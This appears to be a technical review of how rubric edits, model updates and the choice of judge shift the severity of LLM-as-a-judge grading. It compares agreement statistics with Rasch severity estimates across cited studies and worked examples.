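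| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports passed by the judge | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Phi | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Good reports that pass | 23 of 24 (96%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Flawed reports that fail | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |

The gap between phi and kappa is about 0.015 both times because the judge is ten points away from the analysts in each case. Kappa rises slightly, so a team relying on it might conclude that the edit improved the judge. As Rao and Callison-Burch show, accuracy, kappa, phi and F1 (another common summary of correct and incorrect verdicts) all stay the same if we swap the number of good answers that fail and the number of flawed answers that pass. This means that none of them can distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one, as the last two rows of the table do.

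### A benchmark of clear cases

A shift may also be hard to detect if most answers in the validation set are far from the pass threshold. Suppose criterion difficulty and the threshold are both zero, and an edit raises the judge's severity from 0 to 0.5 logits. The chance of a pass falls from 50 to 38 per cent for a borderline answer (θ = 0), but only from 95 to 92 per cent for a strong one (θ = 3).

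If a benchmark consists of 50 strong answers labelled good and 50 equally weak ones (θ = −3) labelled flawed, the judge's expected accuracy drops from 95.3 to 94.7 per cent. Strong answers fail slightly more often, but so do weak ones, and those extra failures count as correct. The pass rate falls by about two points on the benchmark, compared with twelve on borderline answers.

Such benchmarks are easy to create by accident. Teams often plant defects in good answers, and obvious defects produce clear cases. Dropping every answer that annotators disagreed on also favors clear cases.

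Adding borderline answers may not make the shift visible in the agreement figure, because people also find these answers hard to label. If half of them are labelled "pass" and the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, expected agreement is 50 per cent whether the judge passes 50 per cent of them or 38. Borderline answers are still worth adding, because the drop in their pass rate is large and a team can measure it without relying on the labels.

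### Opposite shifts in two domains

Suppose a judge grades 100 summaries of news articles and 100 summaries of meetings. In each domain, people have labelled 60 summaries good and 40 flawed. The old rubric is strict about news and lenient about meetings, and a revision reverses this.

| | News, old | News, new | Meetings, old | Meetings, new | Total, old | Total, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
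| Good summaries that pass | 50 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 110 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Flawed summaries that fail | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 70 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The totals are identical, so any statistic computed from them is too, including the separate rates for good and flawed summaries. Accuracy within each domain is also unchanged, and kappa for news moves only from 0.80 to 0.78. The shift becomes obvious when the team separates good from flawed summaries within each domain. The pass rate has risen from 50 to 70 per cent for news and fallen by the same amount for meetings.

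The numbers are deliberately simple, but judges do behave differently on different material. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study of safety grading, found that agreement between judges varied by criterion and by harm category. According to earlier work cited by Asgari and colleagues, rubric edits can also pass standard validation and still shift a judge's preferences in particular domains.

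*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) computes a separate result for each category of rubric, then averages these into a headline figure so that a large category doesn't swamp a small one. Opposite changes in two categories can still cancel out in that average, in which case they are visible only in the separate results.

### Which statistics to report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 recent papers on LLM judges reported agreement. The choice of statistic usually depended on the type of score, but few papers explained how they handled ties, invalid outputs or refusals to judge. Their checklist of eleven practices starts with naming the type of score. For pass/fail verdicts, they recommend reporting accuracy, kappa and at most one correlation, along with the counts of all four combinations of label and verdict. The counts show whether a judge is strict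 or lenient, which they call "often the most actionable diagnosis". For scores such as 1 to 5, they prefer weighted kappa or another statistic that accounts for order.

They also ask authors to report how they combined criteria. In their example, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that applies to 80 per cent of answers and 0.2 on a hard one that applies to 5 per cent. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. An edit that ruined the judge's grading on the rare criterion would barely affect the pooled figure.

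Some rubrics let the judge answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch think a change in how often it does so is often the first visible symptom of an unstable prompt. Such a change can also make agreement look better. If a judge is right on 80 out of 100 answers, and an edit makes it abstain on 20, 12 of which it had judged wrongly, its accuracy on the remaining 80 is 90 per cent, although its verdicts on them have not changed.

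Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise the usual reliance on exact agreement because it ignores chance and overstates how well judges can tell answers apart. In an extreme example from Asgari and colleagues, a rubric that failed nearly every report was 89 per cent accurate on a set in which 90 per cent of the reports were flawed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a judge's scores to correlate sufficiently with human scores, then requires its kappa to be within one standard deviation of the human raters' average of 0.801. The second step can catch a judge that orders answers well but scores them too low. However, a judge that moves from slightly too lenient to slightly too strict could pass both steps before and after the change.

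*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the share of positive cases that a judge identifies and the share of negative cases that it identifies. Unlike accuracy and kappa, this average does not depend on how many answers of each kind are in the validation set. In 75 per cent of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the one that was best at ranking models, compared with 68 per cent for accuracy and 62 per cent for F1.

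Collot and colleagues prefer one number to the two separate rates because one judge may be better on the first and another on the second. That is a sensible reason when a team has to choose a judge, but comparing rubric versions is a different task. In the security example, balanced accuracy rises from 82 to 86 per cent. Their own formula for the pass rate that a judge reports shows what this leaves out:

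reported pass rate = a·x + b·(1 − x)

Here x is the true share of good answers, a is the share of good answers that pass, and b is the share of flawed answers that pass. If 80 per cent of the agent's reports are good, the judge passes 83 per cent of all reports before the edit and 65 per cent after it. The judge's balanced accuracy is higher after the edit, but anyone who compares this month's pass rate with last month's will think the agent has become much worse.

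Comparing two statistics can sometimes reveal more about how judges differ than either can alone. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compares Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on scores, with Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement on their order. If judges differed only in severity, alpha would be low and the correlation high. The two were nearly identical, so the benchmark's three judges disagreed about which answers were better as well as how strictly to grade.

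### Agreement and severity in the DICES safety ratings

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied traditional statistics and a many-facet Rasch model to the same human ratings. The ratings come from DICES, a public dataset in which people assess the safety of conversations with a chatbot. They used five raters and 100 conversations. Every rater had answered "no" (0), "unsure" (1) or "yes" (2) to six questions about every conversation, such as whether it contained harmful content or misinformation.

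The raters agreed poorly. Pairs of raters gave identical answers between 28 and 63 per cent of the time. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings vary much less between raters than between conversations, averaged 0.24 over the six questions. It was 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for violations of policy guidelines. These figures don't show which raters are harsh or lenient.

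The Rasch analysis estimated the five raters' severities at −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a range of 2.49. Infit was between 0.89 and 1.16 for all five, well within the acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters were applying different standards consistently, which may be a legitimate difference of opinion about harm. In the model, "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked more like a yes/no question.

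The severity estimates are useful, but the comparison overstates the Rasch model's advantage because the traditional analysis left out the raters' average scores. All five raters rated the same conversations, so their averages are directly comparable, and a plot of the raw scores in the same study shows the most severe rater giving scores close to zero. As with the ratings of hateful comments, the rater who counts as most severe was the most tolerant.

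Different standards also cannot explain all the disagreement. A difference in severity has little effect on correlations, yet on policy violations two of the raters had a correlation of −0.17. Raters with good infit could still disagree substantially about which conversations were harmful, because the estimated harmfulness of the conversations spanned only 1.7 logits, and the model predicts a lot of chance variation when conversations differ so little. Both analyses also suggested that the six questions measure several different things. If so, a single severity figure for each rater is an average over separate standards.

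### What a careful set of statistics would catch

A team can detect all three invented shifts without a Rasch model. In the first, where agreement stays at 70 per cent, the average difference between judge and human scores changes from +0.3 to −0.3, so the team can detect the shift by keeping the sign of the difference. The second shift appears in the pass rate of borderline answers, and the third in the pass rates for good and flawed summaries within each domain.

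*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) lists the average score that each of five judges gave on each of five criteria. Gemma-4-31B has a higher average than the other four judges on every criterion, so the averages alone are good evidence that it is generally lenient.

The team can also count the verdicts that changed between two versions of a rubric. Asgari and colleagues use an exact McNemar test to check whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. In the security example, eight reports went from pass to fail and none went from fail to pass. If both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The same test applied to correct and incorrect verdicts detects no change in accuracy, because four verdicts became correct and four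 became incorrect.

These checks become less reliable as the team divides the data further. Splitting forty reports by label and by four types of cloud service leaves an average of five per group, too few to detect anything but a very large shift. The team also has to choose the right division. In the security example, the edit raises the failure rate for both good and flawed reports, as a uniform increase in severity would. The selective effect appears only when the team separates reports with repair advice from those without it.

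## How far do rubric edits move an LLM judge's verdicts?

Changing only the rubric can make an LLM judge go from passing nearly every good answer to failing nearly all of them. Asgari and colleagues showed this on their security-report task by keeping the reports and the judge the same across rubrics.

### One set of reports, many rubrics

The task has 12 invented cloud accounts. Each comes with an inventory of its settings, which contains two serious weaknesses and several minor issues that a report may mention or leave out. Each account has two correct reports and four with one flaw each: a missed weakness, an invented one, a real weakness placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. Asgari and colleagues planted the flaws, so the labels of the 24 correct and 48 flawed reports are certain. The judge answers a list of yes/no questions about each report, and the report passes only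 if every answer is Yes.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as the judge, passed 96 per cent of the correct reports when it used six questions that an author wrote by hand for each account. It passed only 4 per cent when it used twelve questions that another Claude model, Opus 5.5, wrote from the inventories. It failed every flawed report with both rubrics. The lowest and highest pass rates for correct reports were 2 per cent, with the eight questions that Opus ranked highest, and 100 per cent, with a prompt that only asked for a verdict. With that prompt, the judge also passed every report with a missed weakness, since nothing told it to look for omissions.

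The form of the rubric made little difference. When the judge read the questions as one paragraph, or scored each from 1 to 5, it still passed 96 to 98 per cent of correct reports with the hand-written questions and 4 to 8 per cent with the generated ones. The generated questions were strict because they asked for things the task did not require, such as repair advice. Requiring a Yes to every question makes this worse. If ten questions each independently fail 5 per cent of correct reports, only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten, even though each question looks reasonable by itself. Allowing one No raised the pass rate of one generated rubric from 6 to 69 per cent.

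The hand-written questions had an advantage because their author knew which flaws the reports contained. For later experiments, Asgari and colleagues added 36 reports, 12 of which omit a real weakness that the author had not known about. The hand-written rubric caught none of the 12.

The effect also appears on responses labelled by people. In RAGTruth, a public collection of answers and summaries, annotators marked statements that the source does not support. Asked only for a verdict, the judge passed 81 per cent of the faithful responses. With ten generated questions it passed 41 per cent, while the share of unfaithful responses it caught rose only from 88 to 95 per cent. With the ten questions, it passed 34 per cent of faithful answers and 49 per cent of faithful summaries. One of the ten forbids conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports, and answering a question from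 several passages usually requires some such inference. The form of the rubric did matter on this dataset, since the judge passed 75 per cent of faithful responses when the same ten questions were put in one paragraph. On SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, the ten questions had a smaller effect, lowering the pass rate for faithful summaries from 91 to 77 per cent.

In the security task, a generated rubric was 89 per cent accurate on a set where 90 per cent of the reports were flawed. It passed only 6 per cent of correct reports and failed 99 per cent of flawed ones, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 52 per cent. The hand-written rubric scores about 85 per cent on the mostly flawed set and 90 per cent on the balanced one. A team that validated only on the mostly flawed set would choose the generated rubric, even though it fails nearly all correct reports.

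### Does the choice of judge matter?

Asgari and colleagues conclude that strictness comes from the rubric and that the judge mostly applies it. When they replaced Sonnet with Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5, the judge still passed 96 to 100 per cent of correct reports with the hand-written questions and 0 to 4 per cent with the generated ones.

Similar pass rates near 0 or 100 per cent are poor evidence that judges are equally severe, because judges who differ in severity can still agree on clear cases. The difference between 96 and 99 per cent is only three percentage points, but about 1.4 logits.

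Rubrics with less extreme results give better evidence. Using a rubric that Opus revised after seeing labelled examples, all three judges passed between 81 and 83 per cent of correct reports. Across six rubric versions, Haiku and Opus each agreed with Sonnet on 97 or 98 per cent of the individual questions. These three judges are almost equally severe when they answer specific yes/no questions.

Asgari and colleagues also had the judges use a vaguer rubric, rating reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability. A report needed a 5 on each to pass. Haiku passed 12.5 per cent of the correct reports, Sonnet 56 per cent and Opus 79 per cent. If we treat the correct reports as equally good, Haiku is about 3.3 logits more severe than Opus. The rubric gives little guidance on what deserves a 5, so each judge applies its own standard.

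All the judges, rubric writers and revisers in these experiments are Claude models, which may interpret a question similarly because they come from the same company. Judges from different companies may differ more, as the wide spread of average scores in Sunkavalli's essay study suggests. The experiments therefore show that rubric content can have a very large effect, but not that the choice of judge usually has a small one.

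### Asking a model to improve the rubric

Asgari and colleagues also had models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguities. They ran four rounds from each of two starting points, with different results.

The hand-written rubric, the first starting point, passed 97 per cent of the 36 correct reports in the enlarged set. After four rounds of revision by Opus, it passed 6 per cent in one run and 11 per cent in another. Haiku's revisions also lowered the pass rate to 6 per cent, and Sonnet's lowered it to 64 per cent. The revisers mostly added demands for repair advice. Opus's final version had 13 of these demands across the 12 accounts, up from one at the start.

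The second starting point was the rubric that Opus had revised using 36 example reports, each labelled with whether it should pass and how the judge had answered each question. Opus learned from these examples that repair advice was optional, and it added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The pass rate for correct reports rose from 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent, and the rubric caught all 12 reports that omitted an unexpected weakness.

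Reviews without labels then undid part of this. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every account, and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced the question with a closed list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku kept the question but wrote the expected answer into it for several accounts. Before these reviews, the rubric caught 100 per cent of unexpected omissions. Afterwards it caught 25 and 8 per cent in Opus's two runs, 25 per cent with Sonnet and 67 per cent with Haiku.

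The same review instruction thus made one rubric far too strict and the other too lenient about omissions. Both changes were selective. In the second case the judge still caught all 60 reports with planted flaws, and under Opus's revisions the pass rate for correct reports barely moved. The judge had stopped catching one kind of flaw, but a single severity estimate would have shown only that it was slightly more lenient.

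Requiring the reviser to keep the same number of questions did not prevent the drift. Allowing it only to delete or merge questions prevented the drift on the security reports, but on SummEdits this lowered the share of correct summaries that passed by about 8 points. Tests that the model wrote for itself did not reveal the problem either. In one experiment, the model wrote 72 test reports with the verdicts it intended, and the judge agreed on at least 71 of them in every round, yet the rubric still failed 94 per cent of the correct reports outside the test. The model had put repair advice into its own examples of good reports, so the test contained the same mistake as the rubric.

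### Which revisions should a team accept?

Asgari and colleagues propose several checks, or gates. One is a regression test that compares results on labelled reports before and after a revision. Two others examine the questions one by one.

They measure each question's contribution with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If n questions receive a No on a report, each gets a 1/n share of the failure, and the other questions get nothing. The shares are equal because, if we add the questions to the rubric in random order, the verdict turns to a fail when the first of those n is added, and each is equally likely to come first. A share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if the report is correct. A question has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails some flawed report.

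By this measure, the revisers removed the wrong questions. Of the 186 they deleted from the security rubrics, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

The table shows what each gate prevents and how it failed on accounts that the regression gate's labels did not cover.

| Gate | What it blocks | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A revision that loses two or more correct passes, two or more catches, or any unexpected omission on the labelled reports | Sonnet's revision changed no verdict on the labelled accounts but passed only 71% of correct reports on the others, down from 96% |
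| Provenance | Deleting or rewriting questions that came from a person or from labels; new questions that fail over half of all reports | New questions that failed fewer reports got through, and one rubric passed 83% of correct reports |
| Shapley | Deleting a question with a unique catch; adding one with any blame; rewrites that do either kind of harm | The open question about other weaknesses disappeared, and the rubric caught only 25 to 50% of unexpected omissions |
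| Shapley and provenance together | Everything that either gate blocks | A rewritten question looked new to the matching program and got through; correct passes fell from 75% to 58% |

The Shapley gate failed because it had too few examples. When Asgari and colleagues decided which changes to accept, they left out each report's own label so that it couldn't influence that report's result. Each account had only one report with an unexpected omission. Without that report's label, the open question caught nothing that the other questions missed, so it seemed safe to delete. A question that catches a rare flaw will often look useless in a small labelled set.

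The combined gate kept nine of the ten drifting rubrics within five points of their starting quality. On RAGTruth, free revision had cut the pass rate for faithful responses from 71 to 48 per cent, but with the gated rubric it stayed at 71. On SummEdits, the gate recovered only about half of the loss, because much of what the rubric had gained from the labels was in clauses inside questions, and the gate protects only whole questions.

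A regression test can only detect damage to the kinds of answers it contains, and public benchmarks have the same limit. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, rubric edits that passed benchmark validation cut accuracy on other domains by up to 27.9 per cent.

### Fuller descriptions, examples and separate questions

Many edits keep the criteria and explain them at greater length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had each of five models score the same essays once with only the criterion names and the scale, and once with the full rubric text. They report the signed average difference from human scores, so the direction of the shift is visible. The table gives the change in average score when the full text replaces the bare names. A positive number means the judge became more lenient.

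| Judge | ASAP 2.0 (one overall score, 1 to 6) | ELLIPSE (six criteria, 1 to 5) | DREsS (three criteria, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.34 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.28 | +0.02 | −0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.34 | +0.12 | −0.18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.79 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The same kind of edit made every judge more lenient on ASAP 2.0 and harsher on DREsS, so knowing only that the rubric became longer would not have been enough to predict the direction of the shift. On DREsS, all five judges moved by a similar amount, which a many-facet Rasch model could roughly describe with one severity term for the rubric version. On ASAP 2.0, GPT-OSS 120B moved more than twice as far as any other judge, so the model would also need a judge-by-version interaction. However, these differences are in scale points, and equal differences in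 points need not be equal in logits.

ASAP 2.0 has a holistic rubric, with one overall score, while the other two datasets have analytic rubrics, with a score for each criterion. LLM agreement with human raters was highest on the holistic task, with a weighted kappa of up to 0.60, and reached only 0.32 on the six criteria of ELLIPSE. The datasets also differ in their essays and human raters, so this is weak evidence that holistic rubrics improve agreement.

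Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared both kinds of rubric on the same essays and on the same answers to written instructions, and found neither consistently better. With GPT-4o, adding three scored examples and some context to the analytic essay rubrics, and asking about each criterion separately, raised agreement with people on every criterion, by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.12 in Kendall's correlation. Llama 3.1 70B did not benefit as reliably. On one set of essays, the examples and context lowered its correlation for word choice from 0.55 to 0.51.

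Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's correlation because LLM judges and people often use a scale differently. Their figures therefore cannot show a uniform shift in severity, but one result suggests that severity did shift. When the judges answered all the yes/no questions about an answer in a single call, they leaned heavily towards Yes. When they answered each question in its own call, their balance of Yes and No was closer to that of the human raters, and GPT-4o's correlation with the raters rose from 0.17 to 0.46. Splitting up the questions apparently made the judges stricter and more accurate, although no criterion changed.

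Asgari and colleagues found no such dependence among the Claude models. Placing a question in a longer or shorter list changed 2.1 to 3.5 per cent of the answers, and simply repeating the grading changed up to 3.2 per cent. Their judges are newer and their questions more specific, and either might explain the different result.

### Making judges agree with each other

Han and Kim tested whether their rewrites of disputed clauses help. The five judges were three Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Google model. As a control, the editor model that rewrote the disputed clauses also rewrote an equal number of the other clauses, chosen at random.

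On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control, so the choice of clauses mattered, not just the rewriting by a model. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the estimated difference in Kendall's correlation was −0.007, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and open-ended dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

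A clearer clause can lead all the judges to the same reading even if it isn't the one the experts intended. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, also distinguishes agreement from validity. Like other agreement statistics, alpha also doesn't show which way scores moved. If two judges average 3 and two average 4, all four can come to agree at either score.

### Edits that should change nothing

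A control rewording is an edit meant to leave the rubric's meaning unchanged. It shows how far wording alone can move the scores, and a shift has to be larger than that before a team attributes it to a change in the criteria.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed only the numbers on the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A reversed score s converts back to the usual scale as 6 − s. If the judge follows the descriptions, the converted scores should match the scores it gave on the original scale.

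To allow for random error, Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on 98 per cent of repeats but only 81 per cent of reversals. GPT-5.4 did so on 86 per cent of repeats and 82 per cent of reversals. Renumbering therefore accounts for a drop of 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference we would miss if we compared only the reversals. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower after reversal than between repeats in 34 of 35 cases. Reversal affected most judges less when they checked a summary's facts against the article than when they rated its coherence or relevance.

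Kim and colleagues count changed scores but do not report their direction, which likely depends on the quality of the answer. A judge that ignored the new numbering entirely would still write 5 for an excellent answer, which converts to a 1, and 1 for a very poor answer, which converts to a 5. A middling answer would keep its 3. Good answers would lose points and bad ones would gain them, so the average might hardly move. The actual judges must have followed the new numbering most of the time, or agreement would have collapsed.

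Reversing which end of the scale means "excellent" can still change how systems rank. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on BiGGen-Bench, a test of many different abilities, the rankings from the two scales had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. For two of the seven judges, the reversal changed the top system on that benchmark.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, used more ordinary rewordings. They gave GPT-4o-mini a standard rubric, a paraphrase and a version in reverse order, and compared several scoring methods on essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. Weighted kappa tended to change more for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than for the team's own system, RULERS. RULERS converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to quote evidence, then adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores on up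 to 200 labelled examples.

That last step makes the stability hard to interpret. Repeating the adjustment after every edit will remove most of a uniform shift in severity, whether or not the judge's underlying decisions have changed. A team may want this for its final scores, but to learn what an edit did to the judge, it needs to look at the scores before the adjustment.

### When does a judge follow the rubric at all?

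All of this assumes that the judge reads the criterion and applies it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by reversing criteria. They used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors, and answers from the models Gemma and LLaMA. For each conversation, another model rewrote one criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the same answer against both versions. Its verdict should have switched each time, but it did so for 16.8 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent of LLaMA's.

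The breakdown of the verdicts suggests that much of the judge's failure to switch is due to extreme severity, not simply to ignoring the rubric. A judge that rejects nearly every answer will rarely change its verdict when the rubric changes. This one marked 82 per cent of Gemma's answers and 65 per cent of LLaMA's as violating both versions. If every answer satisfied exactly one version, a perfect judge would return "satisfied" half of the time. This judge did so in about 9 per cent of its verdicts on Gemma and 19 per cent on LLaMA.

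Some of those double failures may be correct. For example, a criterion might require the answer to recommend calling an ambulance, and the reversed version might require it to advise against calling one. An answer that never mentions ambulances fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, which should have removed obvious errors, but a reversal like this one would still look proper.

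The choice of judge also limits the result, because a judge that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will not notice a reversed criterion either. The judge here was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and another written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 38 per cent of 493 pairs and both wrong in 18 per cent.

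Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They treat this as a warning that verdicts may reflect the wording of the rubric more than the answer. But the prediction would partly succeed even with an excellent judge, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. A Rasch model represents this with its difficulty term.

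The Claude judges in the security task clearly followed their questions. They failed reports that lacked repair advice when a question asked for it and passed the same reports when no question did. Yet strong models are not reliable on every criterion. In *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judgments on single criteria, GPT-4o and Claude-4.5 struggled with the hard cases. Judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they reasoned explicitly before the verdict. Newer models are not always better at following the text. Gemma-4-31B, released in 2026, was among the judges most affected by a renumbered scale.

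A judge may also respond to a criterion without keeping it separate from the others. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested for this in 25 small language models scoring English essays. They compared the models' internal activity on good essays and on versions made worse in one respect, such as grammar, and used the difference as a "grammar direction". Pushing the activity along that direction changed the score. But when an essay had bad grammar, pushing along the grammar direction helped only about 2 per cent more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. The models seemed to rely on a general sense of quality rather than a separate one for each criterion. None of them had been trained to follow instructions, so this may not apply to the models people use as judges. If it does, an edit to the grammar criterion could also move the scores for vocabulary.

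So if scores do not change after an edit, the edit may have been harmless or the judge may not have applied it. A team can distinguish the two by including answers whose verdicts should change. To test the clause about repair advice, it could grade pairs of reports that are identical except that one contains the advice. If both reports in a pair get the same verdict under the new rubric, and neither fails on another question, the judge is not applying the clause.

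## What have Rasch analyses of LLM judges found?

Rasch analyses have found large differences in severity between LLM judges, but nearly all of them compare judges that follow the same rubric. The most thorough analysis, Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading, also tests a reworded rubric, a restructured one and five model updates.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli had twelve models from four companies grade 977 essays in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The Portuguese essays are practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, whose essays are graded on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. The English essays come from ASAP, a public collection where two trained raters had already scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 graded only the Portuguese essays because its provider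 cut off access partway through the study. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores.

The analysis uses the ordinary many-facet Rasch model, with an extra facet for the repeated scorings. It sets the severity of the human scores to zero, rather than the panel's average, so it can show whether the whole panel is harsher than people are. This zero point is imperfect for the Portuguese essays, because their scores come from essay-correction websites that do not record who marked what. Moving it would not change the differences between judges.

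Eleven of the twelve judges scored more harshly than the humans did. Llama 3.3 70B's average was 30 points above the human average and Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it, so the two judges differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, or 2.72 logits. The judges' correlations with the human scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, did not reflect these differences in severity. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, yet its average was 147 points below the human average.

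On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1 per cent of the score range. The judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent of it, depending on the essay set. Because eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'. Other human panels are much more divided than this pair. Eckes's raters of German writing differed even more than the twelve judges did, although logits from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

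Differences in judges' severity accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Another 14.3 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which correcting for severity cannot remove. Random variation between repeated scorings contributed 7.8 per cent. Setting the sampling temperature to zero moved no judge's average by more than 9 points, so this randomness did not cause the differences in severity.

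The judges' harshness also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this difference comes from chance errors in the human scores used to rank the essays, which also distort checks on re-scored papers. To remove that effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. On two of the four essay sets, every judge was still more lenient on weak essays than on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, of long narratives, showed the opposite. A single severity estimate for each judge averages over these differences.

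### Rewording and restructuring the rubric

Sunkavalli paraphrased each rubric and had eleven judges grade 250 Portuguese and 350 English essays with the paraphrased versions. Sunkavalli measured stability as Kendall's τ between the judges' severity rankings under the two wordings. It was 0.89 in Portuguese, above the criterion of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set, and 0.56 in English. Of the 55 pairs of judges, about 3 switched order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

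The English result may overstate the paraphrase's effect. On the first English essay set, nine of the eleven judges had severities within 7 percentage points of one another, so small shifts could change their order. The paraphrase did move some judges relative to others, though, and the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges on that set shrank from 33 to 26 per cent of the score range.

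Neither value of τ measures how far the paraphrase moved any one judge, because τ ignores a shift that all the judges share. A team can use the test to check whether a judge that is harsher than others remains so after rewording. But a team that has revised its rubric usually wants to compare the same judge before and after, which requires the change in each judge's own scores.

Changing the structure of the rubric had a large effect. Sunkavalli had eleven judges grade 125 of the Portuguese essays with a holistic rubric (a single score from 0 to 1,000) instead of the analytic one. The judges' changes in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. One standard deviation is about 180 points, so the range was about −140 to +75 points.

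This comparison kept the essays, language and judges the same, so it is the audit's closest equivalent to a rubric edit, although most edits are smaller. Some judges became harsher and others more lenient, so a Rasch model would need the judge-by-version interaction here too. A team therefore cannot learn how a new rubric will affect its own judge by testing the rubric on a different judge.

### Model updates and "silent drift"

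Sunkavalli had predicted that model updates would cause "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with the human scores stays the same. An update counted as silent only if the change in severity was larger than chance could explain and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in weighted kappa lay between −0.02 and +0.02.

All five updates met the condition on severity, but none met the one on kappa. In four of the five, the interval for the change in kappa excluded zero, so agreement had changed as well as severity. The table gives the results for the Portuguese essays. A negative gap means the judge's average was below the human average.

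| Update | Gap from the human average | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

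The refutation is clear for the two larger Sonnet and Nova shifts and for the step from Sonnet 4 to 4.5. It is weaker for Opus, whose interval of −0.021 to −0.001 missed the equivalence range by only 0.001. The result for Llama is inconclusive, with an interval of −0.013 to +0.030.

In all five rows, kappa is lower the further the judge is from the human average, as expected from its formula. The correlations barely changed after any of the updates. Sonnet's correlation with the human scores rose slightly when it became 133 points harsher, so a team that tracked only the correlation would have missed this drift.

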